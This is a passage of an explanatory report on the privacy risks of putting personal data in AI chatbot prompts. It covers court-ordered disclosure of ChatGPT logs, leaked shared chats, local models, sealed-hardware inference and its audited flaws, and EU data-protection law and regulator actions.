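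The publishers then obtained a disclosure order from Wang, who told OpenAI on 7 November 2025 to produce 20 million conversations. The sample was drawn at random from chats between December 2022 and November 2024, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI to Appeal Ruling to Turn Over ChatGPT User Logs* (2025). Customers of ChatGPT Enterprise, Edu and Business were exempt, as were all API customers. A company that used the API without ZDR was therefore subject to the preservation order but not to this disclosure.

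OpenAI removed identifying details from the conversations but still objected to handing them over. In early December, Wang refused to reconsider. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Fails to Halt Disclosure of 20 Million ChatGPT Logs* (2025) reports her view that OpenAI had not shown how users' privacy was at risk. A protective order also restricted how the parties could use the chats.

OpenAI wanted to produce only the conversations that involved the publishers' works. National Law Review (2026) reports that District Judge Sidney Stein rejected this on 5 January 2026 and upheld the order for the whole sample. The whole sample is more useful for estimating how often ChatGPT reproduced an article, but it also contains conversations unrelated to newspapers. According to MLex's *OpenAI must produce 20m anonymized ChatGPT conversations to news outlets* (2026), Stein found that Wang had "adequately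 balanced ChatGPT users' privacy interests" against the relevance of the logs.

The sample was a small share of the logs OpenAI stores. Data Privacy and Security Insider's *When chats become evidence* (2026) puts the total in the tens of billions. But a frequent user could still be in the sample. If OpenAI drew it from 20 billion conversations, each had a one in 1,000 chance of selection. Someone with 500 conversations in the period sampled would then have had a 39% chance (1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰) that at least one was included.

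In March 2026, Wang ordered OpenAI to produce another 88 million output logs. They date from before OpenAI introduced a filter to stop its models from reproducing protected books and articles, according to Bloomberg Law's *New York Times Wins Bid for OpenAI President’s Diary in IP Suit* (2026). A log of only the model's answers could still contain personal data. The officer's finished letter, for example, would open with "Dear Dr Calloway" and mention her illness.

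The evidence on re-identification gives some reason to doubt the judges' confidence in de-identified chats. Ko and colleagues tested an agent that could still identify someone from masked ChatGPT conversations, but it read 30 of them together, whereas a random sample usually contains few conversations from any one user. The protective order may have protected users more than removing their names did. It restricts what the recipients may do with the text, and the publishers' lawyers have little reason to look for Dr Calloway.

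ZDR would have kept a conversation out of both the preservation order and the sample, because OpenAI would have had nothing to preserve. But it was not available to consumers, whose chats made up the sample. The officer could have avoided this disclosure by using a business account. With a private account, redaction would have added a safeguard in case OpenAI's software missed Dr Calloway's name. It would still have left in her specialty and town, and OpenAI's software might have done the same.

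Text can also reach the authorities without a lawsuit. OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, according to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026). The company gave no earlier figure, so it is unclear whether referrals are becoming more common. Redacting names from a chat would do little to hide a referred user, because OpenAI has their account details.

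### Shared chats in search results

Shared ChatGPT and Grok chats appeared in Google results in 2025, and shared Claude chats did in July 2026. In 2025, ChatGPT users could tick a box to let search engines find a shared chat. OpenAI removed the box after the conversations attracted attention, saying that it made accidental sharing too easy.

These users had chosen to share their chats, but many probably thought that only people with the link would see them. Anthropic's defence that nobody can guess the links is incomplete, because search engines can find links that people post on public pages. Norway's data protection authority said that Anthropic should have foreseen the risk (Mehammer, 2026, *Claude-samtaler ble søkbare for alle*). That criticism seems fair, because two competitors had made the same mistake a year earlier.

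Redaction would have prevented much of the harm. A shared page shows the provider's copy of the conversation, so if the officer's software had replaced Dr Calloway's name before sending the letter, the page would show "[PERSON_1]", even if the software restored her name on his own screen. A search for "Ruth Calloway" would not find the page, but someone searching for paediatric cardiologists in Harrowmere might still find it and learn about her cancer.

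ZDR would have prevented the exposure, because a provider that stores no conversations cannot publish one at a web address. It would also have removed the share button that the officer wanted to use. Users of consumer chatbots can limit exposure by not sharing chats that mention other people and by deleting old links, though copies that search engines or archives have already made may remain.

### Bugs, leaks and thefts

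Stored prompts have also leaked through security failures. On 20 March 2023, a bug in ChatGPT showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. OpenAI said users might also have seen the first message of someone else's new conversation if both were active at about the same time. The bug may also have exposed details such as names, email addresses and the last four digits of card numbers for 1.2% of the paying subscribers who were active during a nine-hour period.

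ChatGPT writes a chat's title from its content, so the chat containing the officer's letter might have been titled "Sick leave letter for Dr Calloway". With her name redacted from the prompt, the title would have revealed very little. Redaction could not have protected the subscribers' payment details, which OpenAI held in their accounts.

In a more serious failure, DeepSeek left a database open to anyone on the internet, with no password. Researchers at the security company Wiz found it in January 2025. It contained more than a million lines of logs, including chat histories and secret keys. DeepSeek closed it after Wiz reported the problem, but Wiz's discovery does not show whether anyone else had already copied the data.

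Redaction would have reduced the damage, though health details and descriptions of people's lives would have remained. A promise to delete prompts would have helped only if DeepSeek's engineers had deleted them from this database, and engineers can easily overlook debugging logs when they delete customer data.

Intermediaries can leak prompts too. In February 2025, someone on a hacking forum claimed to have stolen more than 34 million lines of conversations, along with the email addresses and phone numbers of 30,000 users, from OmniGPT, a service that gave users access to several companies' models through one website. If the claim was true, a ZDR agreement between OmniGPT and the model providers would not have prevented the theft, because OmniGPT kept its own copies. Redaction on the user's device would have removed many names before the text reached OmniGPT. A ZDR agreement with a provider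 also wouldn't stop the dishonest routers that Liu and colleagues found from copying prompts, since a router handles a prompt before any provider's retention terms apply.

In November 2025, attackers broke into Mixpanel, a company that analysed website traffic for OpenAI, and obtained the names, email addresses and approximate locations of some API customers, but no prompts. Redaction and ZDR would not have helped, because neither covers account data. The stolen details could help the attackers write convincing emails to steal a password or an API key. With the hospital's key, a thief could send requests in its name and might be able to download the files it had stored with OpenAI, including Dr Calloway's absence record if nobody at the hospital had deleted it.

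## Running models locally or on hardware the provider cannot read

A provider cannot leak or hand over a prompt that it never held in readable form. An ordinary laptop can now run a model that could probably draft the letter to Dr Calloway, but the strongest downloadable models need a specialised server and trail the best hosted ones by several months. Well-configured hardware that the provider cannot read slows a model by only a few per cent. However, auditors found serious flaws in one large system before its launch, and few of the leading models run on such hardware. Computing on encrypted text would remove the need to trust the hardware, but it is still far too slow.

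### What a laptop or a company server can run

Many developers publish their models' weights, the numbers a model learned in training, so anyone can download a model and run it without sending text to another company. Memory is the main limit. If software stores each weight in four bits, a common way to shrink models, a model with 9 billion weights takes up 4.5 GB and fits on an ordinary laptop.

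The table applies the same calculation to larger models. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) tests the first four on Nvidia B200s, data-centre chips with 183 GB of usable memory each. The investor Tunguz gives the size of the fifth, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026.

| Model | Weights | Memory at four bits each | Hardware with enough memory |
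|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 9 billion | 4.5 GB | An ordinary laptop |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 72 billion | 36 GB | A workstation with a 96 GB graphics card |
| Nemotron 3 Super | 120 billion | 60 GB | A workstation with a 96 GB graphics card |
| MiniMax-M2.7 | 229 billion | 115 GB | One B200 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 1,400 GB | Eight B200s |

A model also needs memory for the text it is processing. Eight B200s would have only 64 GB left for that after loading Kimi K3.

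The research group Epoch AI estimates that the best downloadable models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. That is about the gap between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. *How far behind are open models?*, a LessWrong post based on 17 benchmarks, puts the lag at four to six months on public tests but eight to ten months on tests whose questions outsiders can't see. Public scores may therefore make open models look better than they are. Both estimates describe the strongest open models, so the model on the officer's laptop is probably much further behind.

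How much this matters depends on the task. Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026) predicts that businesses will increasingly use open models for repetitive work, and a letter about sick leave is fairly routine. Whether the hospital could dismiss a doctor with cancer is a harder question, and a wrong answer from a weak model could hurt Dr Calloway more than a stored prompt would.

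### Risks on the user's own machine

With a local model, prompts no longer pass through the gateway, the reseller or the provider, but they can still be exposed on the computer that runs the model. If the hospital runs it on its own server, the server's administrators may be able to read the prompts. If the officer uses his laptop, a thief or malicious software could find the letter on its disk.

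Other AI features on the same device may also read the text. The newest assistants from Apple and Google can read the screen, for example to add an event to a calendar. *Signal blocks AI assistants from snooping on your encrypted messages* (Cluley, 2026) reports that the messaging app Signal has begun to block these assistants from reading conversations. *Signal's Meredith Whittaker says AI chatbots 'are not your friends'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Signal's president regards AI agents such as Microsoft's Copilot as a backdoor to private data. If the officer drafts his letter with a local model and then asks an assistant about the open window, the assistant may send the text to a company's servers.

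These risks also exist on a computer that uses a hosted model, so running the model locally still reduces the total risk. Portnoy and Klosowski of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, consider AI features less concerning when they run entirely on the device (*Secure Messaging and AI Remain In Conflict Despite the Promise of TEEs*, 2026).

### Splitting the task between two models

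A user who needs a stronger model can use a local one to control what is sent to it. *PAPILLON* (Li, Raghuram and colleagues, 2024) describes an early system of this kind. A small local model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the private prompt and writes a new one for a hosted model, GPT-4o mini. The local model then combines the hosted model's answer with the original prompt to produce the final text.

For the officer's letter, the hosted model might receive only a request for "a warm but formal letter to an employee on long-term sick leave". The local model would then add Dr Calloway's name. Ordinary redaction would leave her specialty and town in the prompt, but a local model can drop them because the hosted model doesn't need them.

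Li and colleagues tested the system on 237 real chatbot prompts that involved applications, business information or quoted emails. Each prompt contained about three private details. A language model judged the final answer at least as good as the original answer from ChatGPT or GPT-4 for 85.5% of prompts. On average, 7.5% of the private details reached the hosted model.

If a prompt contains three details and the leaks are independent, that 7.5% average means roughly one prompt in five would leak something (1 − 0.925³ = 21%). The quality figure is also uncertain, because the judge agreed with human raters only about two-thirds of the time in a check of 50 pairs of answers. Li and colleagues chose these kinds of prompts because they often state names and companies outright, so the leakage figure is weak evidence of how often descriptions like "the only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere"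 would leak.

Two later papers try to address such descriptions. *Beyond Direct Identifiers* (2026) considers more than direct identifiers when estimating a prompt's privacy risk. It also notes that the local model doesn't have to query the hosted one for every prompt. *Need to Know* (2026) rewrites prompts using contextual integrity, a theory that judges a disclosure by whether it fits the setting in which someone first shared the information. Dr Calloway's illness is an appropriate subject for the hospital's HR office, but she did not share it with an AI company.

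In all these systems, the weaker model has to select which facts to keep. If it drops a legally relevant fact from the question about dismissal, the stronger model will answer the wrong question.

### How a sealed server proves what it is running

Sealed hardware lets the user send the whole prompt to a large model on someone else's server. The processor encrypts the memory of a protected area with keys that the server's operator does not have. But an operator could also connect users to an ordinary server and claim that it was sealed. The user's device therefore needs proof before it sends anything. The procedure that supplies it, remote attestation, works roughly like this:

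1. When the server starts, the chip calculates a fingerprint of the software it loads. Any change to the software changes the fingerprint.
2. The chip signs a report that contains the fingerprint and ties it to the server's encryption key. The signature traces back to the chip's manufacturer, so the operator cannot simply forge it.
3. The user's device checks the signature and compares the fingerprint with a list of approved software.
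4. If both are correct, the device encrypts the prompt so that only a key inside the protected area can open it. Otherwise it sends nothing.
5. The server decrypts the prompt inside the protected area, runs the model, returns an encrypted answer and deletes the text.

Large models run on graphics chips, which need the same protection. In Nvidia's version, the graphics chip must pass attestation too, and the hardware encrypts the link between it and the main processor.

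Apple's *Private Cloud Compute* describes a system of this kind for requests too demanding for an iPhone. Apple lists the fingerprint of each server's software in a public log that it cannot alter without detection, and promises to publish the software within 90 days so outsiders can inspect it. An iPhone sends prompts only to servers whose fingerprint is in the log. The servers have no remote login for staff and no general logging. Each restart destroys the keys to the server's disk, which makes any leftover data unreadable.

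Private Cloud Compute originally ran only on Apple's own chips. Apple's *Expanding Private Cloud Compute* announces an extension to Nvidia graphics chips in Google's data centres, but Apple still decides which software its devices will accept.

The user's phone can check less for itself with Google's equivalent. Google's *Private AI Compute in the cloud* (2025) explains that the phone tests whether a server can use a particular key, which Google's internal systems grant access to after checking the server's attestation. The user therefore relies on Google to vouch for its own servers. Google publishes fingerprints of the software and planned to let outside experts inspect the attestation evidence.

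Google hired the security firm NCC Group to review the system. The resulting report, *Private AI Compute in the Cloud* (Anderson, Bakos Lang et al., 2025), found strong protection against a rogue employee but concluded that Google could still expose users' data if it decided to "as a whole organization". The reviewers regard this as unavoidable because Google designs the chips that run the model. They did not review the AMD-based platform under many of the servers.

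Confer, Marlinspike's chatbot, offers similar protection from a much smaller company. He says that only users can read their chats and that the big AI companies could build a private service too (Constantin, 2026, *Marlinspike says AI safety builds ‘a machinery of mass surveillance’*). Confer's source code is public (heise online). At launch, it offered 20 free messages a day or unlimited use for $35 a month (Particle.news, *Signal Founder Moxie Marlinspike Launches Confer, a Privacy-First AI Chat Service*). It runs open models, so its answers have the same lag as those of a large local model.

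### Flaws and physical attacks

Attestation can detect tampering only in the things it checks. Trail of Bits' *What we learned about TEE security from auditing WhatsApp's Private Inference* (2026) describes 28 problems, eight of them serious, in the sealed servers that Meta built for WhatsApp's AI features. In one case, the server loaded some settings after the chip had taken the server's fingerprint. An insider at Meta could have used those settings to add code that copied messages, and the attestation report would still have looked valid.

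Another flaw was that an attacker who broke into one sealed server could have kept its report and keys and used them later to run a fake server anywhere. Users' phones would have accepted the fake server. Before launch, Meta fully fixed 16 of the problems and partly fixed four, leaving eight minor ones unfixed. Trail of Bits attributes the serious problems to how Meta built the system, not to the idea of sealed hardware, but expects other companies to make the same mistakes.

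Physical attacks are harder to fix with better software. In *TEE.fail*, researchers placed a device between a server's processor and its memory. The device costs under $1,000 to build, according to SecurityWeek, and the attack works against current Intel and AMD protections. It also defeats Nvidia's attestation, which depends on those protections. Intel (2025) considers such attacks outside the scope of its protections.

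The weakness to physical attacks matters because the people with the easiest access to the hardware work for the company that runs the data centre. Schneier explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that sealed hardware separates the company that runs a chip from the company that secures it. Physical attacks partly undo that separation. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out that users must still trust the cloud company to guard its machines.

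Apple tries to make such attacks less useful. An iPhone encrypts each request so that only a few servers can decrypt it, and the system that suggests those servers has no information about who is asking. Someone who tampered with one server would get a small, random share of requests and could not single out the hospital's.

Researchers cited by Tech Policy Press concluded that sealed hardware does not provide the strict confidentiality of end-to-end encryption. That is a good argument against sending private WhatsApp messages to a sealed server, but a weaker one against sending the officer's letter, because the letter would otherwise reach a provider as readable text.

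### What the operator can still see

Encryption hides the words of a prompt but not the fact that someone sent it. The operator can usually see when a request arrives and roughly how long it is. If users have to sign in or pay, the operator may also know who they are.

Apple and Google both try to prevent requests from being linked to the users who sent them. A relay run by another company hides the user's IP address, and the request carries an anonymous credential instead of an account name. Anderson and colleagues found that the timing of requests through Google's relay might still reveal who sent them under some conditions, though they rated this hard to exploit. Google replied that traffic from many simultaneous users makes it difficult to match requests to users this way.

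These traces hardly matter for Dr Calloway, because a record that the officer used a chatbot on Tuesday reveals nothing about her illness. They could matter a great deal to someone whose partner monitors the household's internet connection.

Operators can still police misuse to some extent. Google runs automated checks on answers inside its sealed servers. Marlinspike proposes that companies monitor models for bad tendencies instead of monitoring users. That might catch a badly behaved model but would be less likely to catch a person misusing a well-behaved one.

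### Computing on encrypted text

With fully homomorphic encryption, the user's device would encrypt the prompt, the server would compute on the encrypted numbers without ever decrypting them, and only the device could decrypt the result. The scheme researchers commonly use for language models can add, multiply and shift encrypted numbers. Engineers have to approximate the model's other operations with long chains of these three, and the server must regularly refresh the encrypted numbers before it can continue.

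*TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) processed an encrypted prompt of 128 tokens, about 100 words, with Llama 3 8B in 94.5 seconds on one Nvidia H100 data-centre chip and in 21.6 seconds on eight RTX PRO 6000 cards. Two months earlier, *An Open-Source End-to-End FHE Implementation...* (Fan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) had needed 366 seconds on one H100.

The times from You and colleagues cover only the processing of the prompt, and the server would have to do more encrypted computation for each further token of the answer. The model is also small enough that the officer could run it privately on a laptop and get his letter much sooner.

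### Cost, answer quality and trust

Asad and Grunseid measured how much sealing slows a model on a server with eight Nvidia B200 GPUs. Well-configured systems lost about 1–3% of their speed, but standard software settings could reduce it by 30–40%. Both researchers work for Confidential.ai, though they say Nvidia has reported similarly low figures. Large providers therefore have little reason to reject sealed hardware because of its speed.

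Availability is a bigger obstacle. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) reports that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring the technology to hosted models, but says there is a substantial gap between demonstrations and working products. Apple's and Google's systems power features of their own products, so they do not directly replace the API behind a hospital's HR application.

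| | Local model | Local and hosted models together | Sealed hardware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Little on an existing laptop, but the largest models need a specialised server | A local computer and the usual price of the hosted model | A few per cent of speed if well configured |
| Answer quality | Months behind the best models on a large server, and further behind on a laptop | Often close to the hosted model's, if the local model keeps the right facts | The same as without sealing, but with fewer models to choose from |
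| Whom the user must trust | Whoever manages the computer, and the makers of other software on it | The same people, and the provider with any details that slip through | The chip makers, the service's developers and whoever guards the servers |

The officer's letter is easy enough for a local model, and using one would also mean the hospital didn't have to assess anyone else's servers. The hospital would have a stronger reason to pay for sealed hardware if it wanted a model to work through long case files, where a small model is more likely to miss something and redaction would remove too much. It should then ask for an independent audit and for software that outsiders can inspect, because its own staff could not have found the flaws in WhatsApp's servers by reading marketing material.

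## What regulators and the law require of senders and providers

Under EU law, the hospital is responsible for the officer's letter even if software first removes Dr Calloway's name, because the hospital still knows whom the letter is about. Replacing names reduces the risk to her, but the sender usually still needs a contract with the provider. Redaction has more effect under American health-privacy law, which no longer covers a patient's record once a hospital has removed 18 kinds of identifier, provided the hospital knows of no way to identify the patient from the rest. Most regulators have told people to keep personal data out of public chatbots, and few have discussed redaction software.

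### Who answers for a prompt under EU law

The GDPR divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles the data on the controller's instructions. When the officer writes to Dr Calloway as part of his job, the hospital is the controller. A provider that answers the prompt under a business or API contract is normally a processor.

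As the controller, the hospital has most of the duties. It needs a legal ground for using Dr Calloway's data, and a further one because the letter mentions her health. It must also limit the data to what the task needs. A letter about sick leave doesn't need a birth date, so the hospital should have left it out whether or not it had redaction software. Its contract with the provider must cover, among other things, security, deletion and the provider's use of other companies.

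A provider becomes a controller when it uses prompts for its own purposes. Training a new model on stored chats is the clearest case. If a processor does this against its customer's instructions, it counts as the controller for that use under the GDPR. Checking prompts for misuse is harder to classify, because the provider does it partly for the customer and partly to protect itself and the public. The company's conduct counts for more than its label in the contract, so a provider that insists on keeping prompts for 30 days to check for misuse looks more like a controller than one that deletes them when told to.

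| Situation | Who answers for sending the prompt | The provider's usual role |
|---|---|---|
| The officer uses the hospital's business account | The hospital | Processor |
| An HR application sends the prompt through an API | The hospital, with the application's developer usually acting as its processor | Processor working for the developer |
| The officer uses a private account for hospital work | The hospital, which has no contract to cover it | Controller |
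| A private person asks about his sister's illness | Nobody, because the GDPR exempts personal and household use | Controller |

In the last row, the sister can turn only to the provider. In May 2024, a taskforce of EU regulators examining ChatGPT said that OpenAI could not use its terms of service to make users responsible for the personal data in their chats. Anyone who opens a chatbot to the public has to expect people to type such data into it.

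If the officer uses a private account, the hospital probably has a personal data breach, because any unauthorised disclosure of personal data counts as one. The hospital must tell the regulator within 72 hours of learning of the breach, unless harm is unlikely, and it must tell Dr Calloway if the risk to her is high. She could then hear from her employer about the letter, but only if someone at the hospital notices what the officer did.

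### Whether a redacted prompt is still personal data

The GDPR doesn't apply to anonymous data. Companies and regulators long disagreed about whether data counts as anonymous when a code replaces each name and only the sender has the list matching codes to names. The EU's Court of Justice addressed this question on 4 September 2025 in *EDPS v SRB*.

After Banco Popular collapsed in 2017, the consulting firm Deloitte assessed whether the bank's former shareholders and creditors would have done better in an ordinary insolvency (Chiara, 2025). The Single Resolution Board (SRB), the EU body that deals with failing banks, then invited them to comment on whether they should receive compensation. The SRB replaced the commenters' names with codes and passed some of the comments to Deloitte, which did not have the list of names. Several people complained that the SRB had not told them Deloitte would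 receive their comments. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees EU institutions, found that the SRB had broken the rules.

The court held that a comment expressing someone's opinion is information about that person. It also held that coded data is not automatically personal for everyone who receives it. If Deloitte had no realistic way to work out who wrote the comments, they could be anonymous for Deloitte but still personal for the SRB. The SRB still had to tell people that Deloitte might receive their comments, because that duty arises when the controller collects the data and depends on whom the controller can identify.

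Dr Calloway's hospital is in Britain, which has its own version of the GDPR, and EU judgments made since Brexit do not bind British courts. If Harrowmere were in Ireland, the redacted letter would be personal data for the hospital, because the hospital has the table linking "[PERSON_1]" to Dr Calloway. Under the court's reasoning, the hospital should then tell its staff that an AI provider receives such letters, even if it redacts them first. The letter would be personal data for the provider too, because a web search for the only paediatric cardiologist in Harrowmere gives her name.

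In July 2026, the European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national regulators, published draft guidance on how to apply the ruling, *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation*. Under the draft, the same data can be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another. The consultation closed on 30 October, so the text may still change.

One part of the draft greatly limits what redaction can achieve in law. According to Stephenson Harwood's *The EDPB's guidelines on anonymisation* (2026), a law firm's summary, the EDPB judges a processor's data from the controller's perspective. If the provider is the hospital's processor, a prompt that is personal data for the hospital is also personal data for the provider, however well the software redacted it, so the hospital would still need its contract with the provider. Taken literally, the rule might even cover a request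 for a letter to "a colleague on long-term sick leave", because the officer knows which colleague he means.

The draft also weakens two common defences of redaction. The EDPB warns against relying on the provider's staff's supposed lack of interest in finding Dr Calloway, because a lack of motive is hard to prove and can change. It says a provider's promise not to identify anyone can only supplement technical measures, since companies can revise or ignore their contracts. The sender must also consider people who might obtain the text illegally, including criminals, if there is good evidence of a real risk.

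The EDPB proposes three tests and presumes that data is anonymous if it passes all of them. Here are the tests applied to the redacted letter and to the vaguer request, as a reader outside the hospital would see them:

| Test | Letter with name, birth date and phone number replaced | Request about "a colleague on long-term sick leave" |
|---|---|---|
| Does a combination of details fit only one person? | Yes, her job and town | No, if several colleagues are on leave |
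| Can a reader link the text to another record about her? | Yes, to the hospital's staff page | Probably not from this prompt alone |
| Does the text support a specific inference that could affect her? | Yes, that she has had cancer | Probably not |

If a prompt fails a test, the sender has to show that identification is still unlikely in practice. The redacted letter fails all three tests, and the hospital could not show this convincingly. The vaguer request could also fail if another prompt from the same account mentioned a cardiologist.

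An organisation can assess each recipient separately or use a simpler approach that ignores their differences. The simpler approach may treat some harmless text as personal data, but a hospital that sends hundreds of prompts a day could hardly study what each recipient knows. The EDPB expects AI agents to make identifying people faster and cheaper, so it advises organisations to repeat their assessments periodically.

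Removing the sender's identity from a record does not protect other people named in it. In May 2026, the EDPB's chair sent the European Commission the board's comments on a plan to make Google share search data with competitors (Talus, 2026). The board noted that the anonymisation required by the plan covered only the person who typed a query, and that the GDPR would still protect anyone else whose data appeared in the search records. The board stressed that its comments were specific to that case, but the same reasoning fits a chat log in which the provider has removed the officer's account details and left in Dr Calloway's name.

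### What EU law gives a sender who pseudonymises

In EU law, pseudonymisation means changing data so that nobody can link it to a particular person without additional information, which the controller must keep separately and protect. The officer's redacted letter replaces a name with "[PERSON_1]", and the table stays on the hospital's computer. But the legal definition concerns the whole text, and anyone can identify Dr Calloway without the table, so the letter arguably doesn't qualify as pseudonymised.

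The EDPB published draft guidelines on pseudonymisation in January 2025. According to SCL's summary, *EDPB adopts pseudonymisation guidelines and provides guidance on cooperation with competition authorities*, pseudonymised data remains personal if the controller or someone else can link it back to an individual. Pseudonymisation can still help the controller meet its duties to keep data secure and to build privacy into a system from the start. It can also make it easier to rely on "legitimate interests", a legal ground that weighs the organisation's needs against the effect on the person.

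The January 2025 draft's statement that data remains personal if "someone else" can link it back fits poorly with *EDPS v SRB*, which came out eight months later. The EDPB held a meeting about the ruling in December 2025, with 115 participants from companies, campaign groups, universities and public bodies. According to Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Report on Stakeholder Event on Anonymisation and Pseudonymisation*, the discussion was meant to inform the board's work on its anonymisation and pseudonymisation guidelines. A hospital that relied only on the draft would be following advice written before the main judgment on the subject.

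### The proposal to change the definition

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed changes to the GDPR in a package called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposed definition of personal data, information would not necessarily have been personal for one organisation just because another could identify the person. A separate provision, Article 41a, would have let the Commission specify when pseudonymised data stops being personal for certain organisations.

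Supporters of the changes wanted legal certainty. *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026), a post on the law and economics blog *Truth on the Market*, is by people who had backed both changes because they would write the court's approach into the law. The D9+ business federations (2026), from 11 EU countries, told the EU institutions that dropping the changes was "not a good idea".

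The EDPB and the EDPS opposed the Digital Omnibus's proposed changes to the GDPR definition of personal data. They argued in a joint opinion that a definition "should say what personal data is, instead of what it is not", as quoted in IAPP's *EU member states' leaked Digital Omnibus compromise proposal eliminates revised GDPR definition*. They also objected to letting the Commission decide what falls outside data protection law. White reports in *EU member states finalize Digital Omnibus negotiating stance* that Wojciech Wiewiórowski, the head of the EDPS, said the change would significantly narrow the concept of personal data.

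The critics have won so far. National governments, negotiating through the Council of the EU, removed both provisions from their draft in February 2026. In a later compromise text, the Council proposed a new article on pseudonymisation instead. Its final negotiating position, agreed on 21 October, keeps the existing definition and adds wording on pseudonymisation. At that point the European Parliament had not settled its own position, which it must do before the two can negotiate. Pliauškaitė reports in *Notes from the IAPP Europe* that the package was still going through the legislative process on 3 December.

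None of these versions would make the officer's redacted letter anonymous, because both the hospital and the provider can identify Dr Calloway. The Commission's version would have mattered more for thoroughly rewritten text, where it could have helped a provider argue that a prompt was not personal data in its hands, even though the hospital could still identify the person.

### What regulators have done about staff and chatbots

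B.T.'s *Tilsyn ser flere sager om deling af personoplysninger med AI* (2026) reports that Danish regulators received at least 77 notifications of breaches involving chatbots between early 2024 and October 2026, according to figures obtained by the broadcaster TV 2. Of these, 49 came in 2026, up from 28 in the previous two years combined. Public employees had shared names, national identity numbers and health information. One person at an after-school club had uploaded photographs of the children to ChatGPT to make funny football pictures for the World Cup.

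Some of the increase may reflect greater awareness of the duty to report. But the true number of incidents is almost certainly higher than the number reported, because organisations seldom see what staff type into private accounts.

On 1 December 2026, the Danish regulator, Datatilsynet, said that most of the organisations already had internal rules and had made staff aware of them. In *Skærpet fokus på utilsigtet brug af personoplysninger i AI* (2026), it concluded that such measures are often not enough on their own. It will now look at whether organisations that handle a lot of personal data also use technical measures as far as possible and check that these work, for example by logging employees' use of AI and inspecting samples.

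Datatilsynet had reached a similar conclusion about Kerteminde, a Danish municipality. It opened a case in June 2026 after press reports about the municipality's use of AI to prepare cases and write texts. Kerteminde had made only one AI tool generally accessible on its computers, told staff not to use it for casework or personal data, and assessed the risk that they would do so anyway. Datatilsynet stressed that the municipality needed suitable safeguards, possibly including technical ones, because instructions and bans are generally not enough. It then closed the case without further action and without reviewing the rest of the risk assessment.

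An employer in Kerteminde's position could block unapproved tools, warn staff when they paste an identity number, or run a detector on each prompt before it is sent. Datatilsynet did not recommend any of these by name. It did suggest logging, but a log that includes the text of prompts is another copy that the colleagues of someone like Dr Calloway may be able to read.

The Dutch regulator issued a similar warning in August 2024, after receiving several breach notifications. In one case, an employee of a doctors' practice entered patients' medical data into a chatbot against the practice's rules. In another, someone at a telecoms company entered a file containing customers' addresses. The regulator told employers to set clear rules about chatbots and, if they let staff enter personal data, to get the provider to agree not to store it. This advice is closer to the contractual approach than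 to redaction.

The information commissioner of the Australian state of Victoria went further and ordered the state's child protection department to block ChatGPT and similar tools by 5 November 2024 and keep them blocked for two years. In September 2024, the commissioner reported that a child protection worker had entered names and sensitive details about a family into ChatGPT to help write a court report. The resulting text played down the danger to the child. It presented a doll as a sign that the parents provided suitable toys, although the father had allegedly used it for sexual purposes.

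Redaction would have kept the family's names from OpenAI, but the model could still have misjudged the doll. A block dealt with both problems, though it also stopped staff from using those tools for harmless tasks. In another Australian case, a contractor for the New South Wales Reconstruction Authority uploaded a spreadsheet of more than 12,000 rows to ChatGPT in March 2025. It held personal details of people who had applied to a programme for flood-damaged homes, and the authority estimated that up to 3,000 were affected.

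Italy's regulator took the best-known action against a provider. At the end of March 2023, it ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, days after a bug showed some ChatGPT users the titles of other people's chats. OpenAI blocked access in Italy and restored it about four weeks later, after giving users more information and a way to object to their data being used for training. In December 2024, the regulator announced a €15 million fine. It found that OpenAI had trained its models without an adequate legal basis, had not told people enough about this, had not reported the March 2023 breach to the regulator, and had no proper age checks. A court in Rome annulled the fine in March 2026.

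The Italian case concerned OpenAI's conduct as a controller, so it offers little guidance to an employer deciding what to put in a prompt. The Danish, Dutch and Australian cases are more useful for that, but they all involved staff who sent data to a public tool without permission. None establishes what a regulator would accept from a hospital that had bought a business account and redacted its prompts.

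### Sending prompts to the United States

The GDPR also restricts sending personal data outside the European Economic Area, and many of the leading providers are American. Since 2023, European organisations have been able to send data without further arrangements to American companies that have joined the EU–US Data Privacy Framework. The European Commission approved the framework because it judged that the United States protects the data well enough.

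That approval depends partly on the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, which polices companies' compliance. On 29 June 2026, the US Supreme Court ruled in *Trump v. Slaughter* that the Constitution allows the president to dismiss the agency's members at will. EU treaties require independent oversight of data protection, so the ruling could change the rules for European data, according to WSGR Data Advisor's *SCOTUS Ruling Calls into Question EU-U.S. Personal Data Flows* (2026).

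The Danish regulator reacted within days. On 1 July, it encouraged organisations to revisit their assessments of transfers to the United States, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Denmark* (2026), but it did not ban the transfers.

noyb, the campaign group led by the lawyer Max Schrems, whose cases brought down two earlier EU–US arrangements, wants the Commission to withdraw its approval of the current framework. In *US Supreme Court just blew up EU-US Data Transfers*, noyb counts 259 references to the FTC in the Commission's decision and says the framework's whole structure has collapsed. But EFDPO, a European federation of data protection officers, points out in *Does the U.S. Supreme Court's Decision Change the Rules* that the judgment was not directly about data protection. The framework was also still in force on 21 July, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Is this the end of the DPF?*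 (2026).

noyb's claim of a collapse is premature, since the framework stands until the Commission withdraws its decision or the Court of Justice annuls it. The EU's lower court, the General Court, rejected a challenge to it in September 2025, as Mondaq's *EU-US Data Privacy Framework* describes. That judgment came before *Trump v. Slaughter*, however, so it doesn't settle whether an agency whose members the president can dismiss is independent enough.

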